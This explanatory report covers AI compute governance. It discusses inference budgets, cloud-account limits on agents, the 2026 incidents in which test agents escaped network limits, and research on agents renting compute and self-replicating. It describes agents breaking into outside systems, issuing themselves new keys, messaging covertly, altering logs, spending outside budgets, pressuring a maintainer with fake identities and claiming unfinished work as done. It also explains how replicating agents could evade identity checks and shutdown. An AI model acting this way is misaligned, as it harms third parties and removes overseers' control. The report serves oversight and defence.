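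They then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or different agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000, so the average cost per solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the five as a benchmark score, because the conditions varied.

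Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none. Across all the conjectures it tried repeatedly, about 7% of attempts succeeded. At that rate for every conjecture, the 172 attempts would have produced about twelve solutions. But Astra tried each of the 56 only about three times, and a model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. More spending might therefore still solve some of them.

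Requiring a formal proof may also hide some of a model's ability. According to Epoch AI, when an OpenAI model resolved an earlier Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, while the later formal version in Lean was 1.2 million lines of code.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. OpenAI did not follow the benchmark's fixed budget in that work, so the results cannot show how much came from a better model and how much from spending.

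In AISI's cyber tests, one recent model completed longer tasks when it had a larger token budget. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier kept to the lower budget because models given more tokens succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

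| Tokens per task | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Time horizon of about 2 hours at the current frontier |
| 10 million to 50 million | About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks solved only in this range |
| 30 million | Smallest budget with which any model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours |
| 50 million | Time horizon of about 14 hours at the current frontier |

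Performance may continue to rise beyond these budgets. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, results were still improving at the test's limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a newer version of the model, whose results levelled off before that limit, after it had completed most of the steps.

In AISI's data, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A low token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI has tested this only on cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

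A better model can also do more with the same token budget. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. For models released over the past year, its trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks.

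### Where extra compute stops helping

Some parts of a job have to wait for others. If a share f of the work can run in parallel on n copies, the job finishes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster, which is known as Amdahl's law. With f = 95%, a thousand copies give a speed-up of 19.6, and the speed-up can't exceed 20 however many copies are added.

Anthropic has run into this limit in its own software development, where human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which draws on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Renting more machines would only add to the code awaiting review.

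A single line of reasoning is also serial. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes about five and a half hours to write a million tokens, and running more copies in parallel does not shorten that time.

Copies that share a job also have to divide the work, exchange results and reconcile conflicting changes. If each of 10,000 copies had to consult every other copy, about 50 million pairs would have to communicate. Small teams with a coordinator avoid most of that communication, but a coordinator's mistake then affects every copy below it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that groups of agents can fail through poor coordination or conflict in ways that tests of a single model cannot reveal.

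Agents do not always use compute well, either. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests them on machine-learning research, where compute is needed for experiments as well as for the agent's own reasoning. In one part, five agents could divide a fixed amount of compute among trial runs of different sizes. They generally performed worse than under a simpler procedure that gave them less choice. GPT-5.4 used little of the available compute and was the only model to improve, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse. Later models may manage compute better, but extra compute is of limited use to an agent that chooses the wrong experiments.

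Repeated attempts also become less cost-effective. If each attempt has a 2% chance of solving a problem, the first hundred raise the chance of success to 87%. A second hundred cost the same but add only 11 percentage points. Even so, large budgets can be cheap compared with human work. AISI cites a test in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, which would have taken an engineer weeks. At the $1.82 per million tokens in the cluster example, a billion tokens would cost about $1,800, though leading models are likely to cost more.

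### Do training-compute thresholds miss these gains?

Some researchers argue that thresholds on training compute don't account for what a model can do with more compute after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU threshold and the rescinded US one impose no obligations on inference. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. Ansari offers these figures as an illustration and provides no measurements to support them.

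According to Ansari's survey of the debate, Pistillo and Villalobos name four ways to build a highly capable model below the threshold: using extra inference compute, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing model. Hooker objects to thresholds more fundamentally, arguing that training compute has no stable relationship with risk.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cite cases in which extra inference made up for a weaker model. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results on particular benchmarks don't establish that a small model with a large inference budget can match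 frontier models on long, open-ended tasks.

The EU's total includes inference only where it generates synthetic training data. As critics correctly point out, it leaves out the computing power customers use to run the model after its release.

Defenders of thresholds see them as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. Ansari describes two groups of defenders. Pistillo and colleagues consider thresholds practical but also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose a detailed method for measuring and updating the EU threshold, but leave open how to enforce rules on inference. Ansari also accepts thresholds as a useful preliminary screen.

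The evidence from 2026 gives the defenders some support. Newer models gained most from large budgets in AISI's tests, and four of the five models tried on the Erdős conjectures made no progress with $300 a problem. A filter based on training compute will catch many of the models that gain most from large budgets, as long as such models continue to need large training runs. Goemans and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the underlying model limits what extra inference can achieve. They reply that even if the best performance requires the best model, cheaper ways to reach a dangerous level of ability make it available to more people.

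A threshold on inference compute would be hard to set. The cluster of 1,000 H100s, running 10,000 copies continuously, would need more than three years to use 10^25 FLOP. A harmful task of ten million tokens would use a tiny fraction of that, while a popular chatbot could exceed any such threshold through harmless conversations. Goemans and colleagues doubt that a cloud provider could reliably detect misuse from the amount of inference alone.

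It may be easier to change how evaluators test the models that a threshold selects. A developer that tests a model with 2.5 million tokens per task can miss abilities that appear at 50 million, and a customer can rent the extra computing power in an afternoon. Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what someone could get the model to do with given resources and time. AISI is working on minimum budgets for tests, which it would set by checking whether adding compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. Such tests could also help the European Commission decide which models below the threshold to designate as posing systemic risks.

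## Limits on AI agents inside a cloud account

A company that wants an AI agent to run experiments or build software may give it a key to the company's cloud account. The agent can then start machines, shut them down and copy data without asking anyone. The provider's software treats a request signed with that key like any other request, so the company has to decide in advance what the agent may start, spend and connect to.

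### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers divide the work of security with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider protects the buildings and hardware, keeps customers isolated from one another, and runs the software that checks permissions and quotas. The customer decides who or what gets a key, what the key allows, which network connections are open and who reads the logs. The division depends on the type of service. For example, a customer who rents a virtual machine has to keep its operating system up to date, while the provider does this for serverless functions. In both cases, the provider's software enforces the permissions the customer sets, even if they were set carelessly.

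In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On the way, they ran their own code on a computer that a customer had rented from Modal, a company that sells isolated environments for running code. They got in through a service that the customer had put online without requiring a login. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Modal's platform and isolation had not been compromised. The weakness was in the part of the system that the customer was responsible for securing.

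### What each limit does

An account holder can restrain an agent in eight main ways.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open | Who has to set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | The files and programs within the agent's reach | Anything the agent can reach over the network; flaws in the isolation | The provider builds it; the customer chooses it and what goes inside |
| Least-privilege permissions | The actions the agent's key allows | Harmful use of permitted actions | Customer |
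| Short-lived credentials | How long a stolen or forgotten key works | Everything that happens before it expires | Customer, using the provider's tools |
| Quota | How many machines run at once | How long they run and what they do | The provider sets a ceiling; the customer can set a lower one |
| Spending cap | The total bill | Harm that costs little | Customer, who may have to build it if the provider offers only alerts |
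| Outbound network rules | The outside addresses an agent can contact | Indirect routes through permitted services | Customer |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but it makes actions traceable | Everything, until someone reads the logs | The provider for actions in the account; the customer for actions inside a machine |
| Stop control | How long a harmful run continues | Damage before someone uses it | Customer |

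Least privilege means giving an access key only the permissions its task requires. An OpenAI article on long-running models describes one that began exploring other machines without a good reason. It got into machines belonging to the employee it was working for, but not those of other employees. Its permissions limited which machines it could get into, but they were still broader than the task needed.

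An expiry date on a key gives no protection if the agent can issue itself a new key, as some of OpenAI's test agents did in July. Every limit in the table has the same weakness, because an agent with administrator rights could loosen a network rule, delete a log or disable the stop control. The account holder has to keep these settings behind credentials that the agent doesn't have. A stop control should shut down the machines from outside instead of relying on the agent's software to exit. Storing logs separately protects them in the same way. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes models that tried to erase or alter records of their work, but none of the observed attempts changed the logs that OpenAI's monitors read.

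*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform that follows this design. An agent tries to improve another AI model by buying training, tests and other services, typically with a budget of $500. The agent holds one key for its run, while the platform keeps the keys to the outside companies' services. Before every call, an authorisation service checks the agent's permissions and remaining budget. When the money runs out, the platform refuses further paid operations and stops any training under way. In an offline experiment, the network rules also blocked an agent's attempt to connect a test to its own machine.

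The $500 budget did not cover the agent's own reasoning, however, and the credentials for that were in the agent's environment. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found them and, after trying about 14 models, made 15 successful requests outside the budget. A second AI agent monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped it. The requests cost about six cents, but the budget would not have stopped much larger spending through the same credentials, because it applied to only one key.

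### Why an alert is not a cap

Suppose a company lets an agent start machines with eight GPUs each, and a fault in the agent's script makes it request more machines than it needs and never release them. *Athanor* (2026), a paper on agents that run training experiments, gives a median on-demand price of $3.49 per GPU-hour. At that price, each machine costs $27.92 an hour.

The company has set an alert at $1,000. Assume that billing data reaches the alert system eight hours late and that an employee takes another two hours to act. If A is the alert level, R the spending per hour, d the delay in the data and h the time a person takes to respond, the bill when the machines stop is

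A + R × (d + h)

The table applies this to three cases, assuming that all the machines start at once. In the first, a hard quota limits the agent to four machines. The other two have no effective quota.

| Machines | Cost per hour | Time to reach $1,000 | Bill when someone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (quota) | $112 | 9 hours | About $2,100 |
| 100 | $2,792 | 21 minutes | About $28,900 |
| 1,000 | $27,920 | 2 minutes | About $280,000 |

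Few customers could get 1,000 such machines on demand in 2026, so scarcity may act as a limit where the account holder has set none. Even with 100 machines, the bill is 29 times the alert level. Lowering the alert level saves little, because almost all of the money is spent during the ten-hour delay.

A quota limits the rate of spending but not the total. Four machines left running for 30 days cost about $80,000. A spending cap limits the total by refusing or stopping work automatically, but a cap that relies on the same late billing data would still overshoot by R × d, or about $22,000 with 100 machines. A stricter cap reserves the money before a machine starts. With $1,000 left, it would allow at most 35 machine-hours, and each machine would need a time limit. However, a cap can end a legitimate job and lose any unsaved work, which gives companies a reason to prefer alerts for systems that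 must keep running.

Limiting the tokens that an agent uses for reasoning is no substitute for limiting its use of the cloud account. In a four-day campaign that *Athanor* describes, the agents' reasoning accounted for only 9% of the total cost of about $11,800. The rest went to GPUs, which mostly kept working while the agents waited for results.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but from 8 July some got online through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than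 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's network rules blocked direct connections but left an indirect route through the shared service. Agents in supposedly separate runs also held the same credential for that service and used it to leave each other messages. On 19 July, agents gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud account. They set up load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and this may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

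OpenAI had plenty of warnings. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. A security tool flagged suspicious scanning on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, took the service offline and blocked the routes it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI did not connect the activity with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

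OpenAI then removed the package service from that environment, initially denied all outbound connections and required every job there to run in a small virtual machine. It also blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. In the longer term, it plans to add a second, independent layer of network controls and extend automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Responders now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and should pause the work if they can't. OpenAI claims its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement in hindsight.

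The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left a connection open. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet connection.

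In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover any of the three until July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

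Nobody had properly checked the network connections before the tests or watched the runs as they happened. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more strictly. It also temporarily halted training, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

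AISI, by contrast, had opened internet access on purpose so that its agents could download tools. It ran cyber challenges 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine.

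AISI's environment had no rule restricting which outside systems the agents could act on, and no monitoring designed for the test. OpenAI notes in its account of the same runs that the agents also had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

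The next incident at OpenAI happened on 20 September, during training. An agent that should have had no live internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and, after a successful trial, sent it 18 questions. Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On the 100 machines in the billing example, that delay would have cost about $7,000.

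OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had already penalised this behaviour.

### Training machines put to other uses

The agents in these incidents were looking for ways to complete their tasks, not for more computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of a model called ROME, describes a case that came closer to diverting machines. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the researchers' training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The paper attributes this behaviour to the AI agents in training, which had no instructions to do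 any of it.

A firewall records connections rather than calculations, so its alerts alone cannot show how many chip-hours went to mining. They did reveal a problem that had not shown up in the researchers' measurements of training progress. An agent that mines on machines already running within its quota would not trigger a quota check, and might not change the bill if the company pays for those machines by the hour.

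### Would better configuration be enough?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. On this view, ordinary good practice would have prevented most of the trouble in 2026. A connection test before the first run would have revealed the open path at Irregular. AISI could have limited its agents to a list of approved sites for downloading tools. OpenAI could have ended its test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the set-up rather than the model, but the mistakes AISI and OpenAI admit in their own reports support much of its case.

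Incorrect settings explain OpenAI's July incident less well, because some of the flaws that agents used were previously unknown and no configuration checklist would have included them. OpenAI had repaired the routes it knew about, and agents found another within days. It could have closed the environment completely, but many agents need software packages or data from elsewhere to do their work, and any service that supplies these can become a way out.

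A large number of runs adds to the difficulty, because the formula for repeated attempts at a problem also applies to finding a gap in a network. If each run independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a gap, there is a 76% chance that at least one of 141,006 runs will find it. OpenAI's agents also passed on what they found, so one success could help many other runs.

In OpenAI's tests, agents with larger token budgets, which allow more reasoning, were also more likely to join the unauthorised exchange of messages. Hard tasks had a similar effect, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. The long runs that let an agent complete difficult work therefore also give it more time to test the limits placed on it.

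All these cases come from testing or training, often without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. In OpenAI's early experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the system instructions and agent software from its products. An ordinary customer may therefore face a smaller risk per run, but is also less likely to have a security team to notice problems.

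Good configuration would probably have prevented most of the incidents, but it cannot be relied on alone to confine agents. OpenAI had spent two months tightening its controls when the September incident exposed a gap in the network rules and a broken stop control. An account holder should expect some limits to fail and arrange the others so that they still work if that happens. Quotas and spending caps would have made little difference to Hugging Face or the other outside victims, because the agents did the damage with machines they were already allowed to use. Those limits mainly protect the account holder from a large bill, while outsiders depend on the network rules and on someone stopping the run in time.

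## AI agents renting computing power for themselves

The agents in the incidents of 2026 ran on machines that their developers could switch off. Some researchers worry that an AI system could keep itself running on compute its developer does not control. They call it autonomous replication or self-replication if the system also makes working copies of itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (its learned parameters), the agent's code and the software needed to run both.

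A person could deliberately launch an agent that rents its own computing power, or an agent could copy itself on its own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the safety organisation Palisade Research, considers both cases and notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability requiring safeguards. Evidence about whether agents can replicate is relevant to both cases, but there is less evidence about whether they would do so on their own initiative. In one laboratory study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model given the opportunity copied what it took to be its own weights to new servers. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken into outside systems and out of a test environment, but that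 full escape is still hypothetical.

### What an agent would need

An AI agent would have to meet five requirements to run itself on rented machines, and an ordinary cloud provider can obstruct most of them.

| Requirement | What it involves | How a provider can obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Downloading a published model or stealing a private one | Not at all for published models; by good security if it stores a developer's private model |
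| Money | Earning it, stealing it or getting it from a supporter | By ending service when payment fails, unless someone else's account is paying |
| Account | Signing up, sometimes with proof of identity, or using someone else's credentials | By checking new customers; stolen credentials avoid this check |
| Hardware | Enough connected accelerators to hold the model | Through low quotas for new accounts; shortages have the same effect |
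| Upkeep | Fixing faults, paying bills and replacing lost machines | By shutting down the machines it identifies |

An agent does not need its own weights or accelerators if it pays a company to run the model. It then needs only a cheap server for its own code, but the company can cut it off. Agents built on Claude or GPT depend on a company in this way because those models have no access to their own weights.

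### RepliBench

In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for these abilities. It divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining weights, obtaining money and compute, deploying copies on new machines, and persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control. It has 20 families of tasks. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text of its summary and 86 in a caption. Agents worked in a closed environment, with simulated cloud and payment services where possible.

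AISI tested seven frontier models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Allowing ten attempts is generous, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet this threshold. A real provider might also notice repeated failed attempts to open an account.

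The models were good at using providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity test, which required getting a fabricated identity past a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check, the kind banks use to verify a customer's identity. Models also had trouble defeating realistic protections on weights and setting up copies that kept running. AISI expected scores on the identity test to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the evaluation.

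Low scores did not always mean a lack of ability. Some models noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue, while others skipped parts that seemed unethical or claimed to have finished without doing anything. AISI treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model probably can't replicate, but it does not treat success on all of them as proof that the model can.

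Scores then rose quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models still did best at obtaining money and compute, and worst at deploying copies and keeping them running. Since the figures leave out nine evaluations, they do not show that models can now pass the identity test.

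AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete several harder steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and no second tries, would pass all four about 13% of the time. AISI had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still found that models could not reliably complete identity checks for cloud access. It also judged that agents could not operate on their own for long enough to escape human control. The second judgement may become outdated sooner. The Palisade paper cites measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months.

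### Newer tests, mostly without a provider

Palisade's experiments, published in May 2026, tested whether agents could take over other computers and run working copies of a model on them. The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The researchers had the Claude agents install Qwen, a model with published weights, as a substitute for Claude, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The experiments therefore did not test whether an agent could steal a frontier model from its developer.

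An agent running on Qwen copied its own weights, and in one run it left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The target machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Palisade also built a simulator, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. In it, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, a figure the researchers present as an upper limit.

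In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They report that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of device. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model with published weights, completed the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think replicators on household devices might take days to double in number, but would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point of control.

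These tests were simplified too. The researchers removed some security steps, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters story. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the tests did not show self-replication because the model directing the experiments ran elsewhere. In a separate experiment, 15 cheap Android TV boxes together ran a relatively large model, but slowly, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

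When an AI agent runs on stolen machines, their owner pays for the electricity and hardware, and an AI company can't stop the agent by refusing service, as *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* notes of its own laboratory study. A cloud provider can do little about this unless the stolen machines are in its data centres. But a large model needs accelerators to run at a useful speed, and an agent that rents them has to pay.

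### The cost of staying on

Eight accelerators running all year use 70,080 chip-hours (8 × 24 × 365). At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, this costs about $140,000 to $210,000. Posted prices in 2026 give a wider range.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices for November across 75 providers. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* quotes a median for the H100 alone and appears on the website of Akash, which itself rents out GPUs. In the table, the lowest H100 prices and Google's list price come from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), and the AWS price comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

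| Price used | Per chip-hour | Eight chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest H100s on marketplaces and small clouds | $1.38 to $1.49 | $97,000 to $104,000 |
| Median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 | $1.60 | $112,000 |
| Median for the H100 | $3.39 | $238,000 |
| Median for the newest chips | $5.45 | $382,000 |
| AWS, prepaid machine with eight H100s | $5.97 | $418,000 |
| Google, on-demand machine with eight H100s | $11.06 | $775,000 |

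The second row mixes the H100 with weaker chips, so it probably understates the price of a machine that can hold a large model. A model with a trillion parameters is too large for eight H100s, and a second set of eight would double the bill. The cheapest offers may also be hard to keep for a year, because accelerators were scarce for most of 2026.

### What agents can earn

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating costs:

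E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. If an agent runs its own weights on rented accelerators, the rent covers most of the cost of running the model and of servers and storage, so it should be counted only once.

There is little evidence on how much AI agents can earn. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, on which leading agents in 2025 completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Newer models may do better. They also cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the median H100 rental price, $200 pays for eight chips for just over seven hours.

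A developer claims to have told several frontier models in November 2026 that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission to act. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, opened a cryptocurrency wallet, created about 40 subordinate agents and won about $5 in online contests in 30 hours, according to OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동* (2026). Five dollars would rent the eight H100s for 11 minutes. The only source for the account is the developer, whose own software let the agent schedule its work and change its code.

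If eight H100s can run 80 copies of a model, as in the earlier estimate, each copy needs to earn only about $8 a day to cover the rent. Nobody has shown, however, that 80 copies could all find paid work for months.

An agent that pays a company to use its model may also need far less money. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of about one dollar an hour, or $168 a week, for MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations. The blogging agent's $200 would have covered that cost for its one good week. But an agent that relies on a company's model would be easier to cut off than one with its own weights.

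### How far providers stand in the way

Qu and colleagues consider self-funding agents a near-term possibility. They point out that cryptocurrency wallets do not require a verified human identity and that some cloud and AI services accept cryptocurrency. An agent might also get computing power without earning money. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Cybernews, mention a model that "scams people for compute credits" as one form replication might take. Stolen credentials would let an agent use an existing customer's account, which has already passed the sign-up check and may have a generous quota. Renting eight H100s at the median price would add about $650 a day to the victim's bill, which a small firm would notice sooner than one that already spends millions on compute.

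The sceptics' best argument is that a self-replicating agent would be easy to notice. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, expects even moderate monitoring to catch an agent that moves 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it takes over a machine. He compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". An expert quoted in Page's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* ranks the threat below ransomware and stolen credentials for now.

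O'Reilly's argument is weaker for rented machines, because cloud customers routinely download large models and a provider has no obvious reason to look closely at an order for eight chips. The argument is much stronger when applied to a frontier model that needs many connected accelerators, or to hundreds of copies that behave in the same way.

Providers can also close accounts. Qu and colleagues accept that a self-funding agent, however much money it has, remains vulnerable as long as it depends on one host or one account with an identity check. To survive, it has to create copies faster than providers remove them. Suppose each copy can finance a new one every 30 days. If providers close copies after ten days on average, each copy finances a third of a new one on average, and the copies eventually die out. If providers take 90 days, each copy finances three, and the number of copies grows.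 Providers therefore don't need to stop every copy at sign-up, but they do need to recognise copies reasonably soon.

The evaluations have barely tested this contest. RepliBench used simulated providers, Palisade's agents took over machines that researchers had prepared, and Zhou and Freeman studied household devices. None of these studies tested whether an agent could pay for computing power from its own earnings and keep its account while a real provider tried to find it.

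Albeu reports that Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside infrastructure already built to run powerful models. An agent there would already have the weights, accelerators and software it needed, and its developer would be paying the bill. If the developer rents that infrastructure, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the copies would run in the account of one of the provider's largest and best-known customers. Identity checks would be useless, and the provider would have little reason to suspect the extra load.

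## What providers can measure and how well they can identify AI training

An unauthorised copy of a model running in its developer's own account would pass every identity check, but it would still occupy chips, draw power and send data over the network. Providers already measure these things to bill customers and keep the machines running. They can use the same measurements to estimate fairly well how much computing power a customer has used. They can also try to work out whether the customer was training a model, but this is harder, and the best experiments so far have used at most eight chips at a time.

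### Five kinds of data

Heim and colleagues divide the information a provider could have about a customer into five kinds, based on conversations with large and small providers and on those providers' privacy policies. A node is a single computer, usually with several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
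|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, network addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes | Not directly, but it can alter its software to mislead, probably at a loss of speed |
| Node | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | As for cluster data |
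| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No; they usually cannot inspect it | Does not arise while providers have no access |

Billing records are the most reliable evidence a provider has, because the provider creates them itself. A customer can give a false name or pay with someone else's card, but it can't rent 1,000 chips and be billed for 100. The records show what the customer rented and for how long, but not what it did with the machines.

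Cluster and node data give more direct information about the job. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often used such data to understand customers' jobs and tune their services. A provider's access to node data depends on the type of rental. When a customer rents a virtual machine, the provider runs its own layer of software on the server. Some customers instead rent a whole physical server, known as bare metal, and run all the software on it. The provider still controls the network and can meter the power supply, but it may be able to get readings from inside the chips only through the customer's software.

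Providers could answer most questions about a workload by inspecting its data, but they promise not to do so without permission or a legal order. Secure hardware may eventually let a customer prove selected facts about its code without revealing the rest.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates billing and usage records as ready for regulators to use now. Their main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they omit hardware that AI companies run for themselves.

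### Counting the operations

Estimating how much compute a customer or a job has used is called compute accounting. The simplest method needs only billing records and two assumptions:

C = N × P × t × U

C is the total number of operations (FLOP), N the number of chips, P the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, t the rental time in seconds, and U the utilisation.

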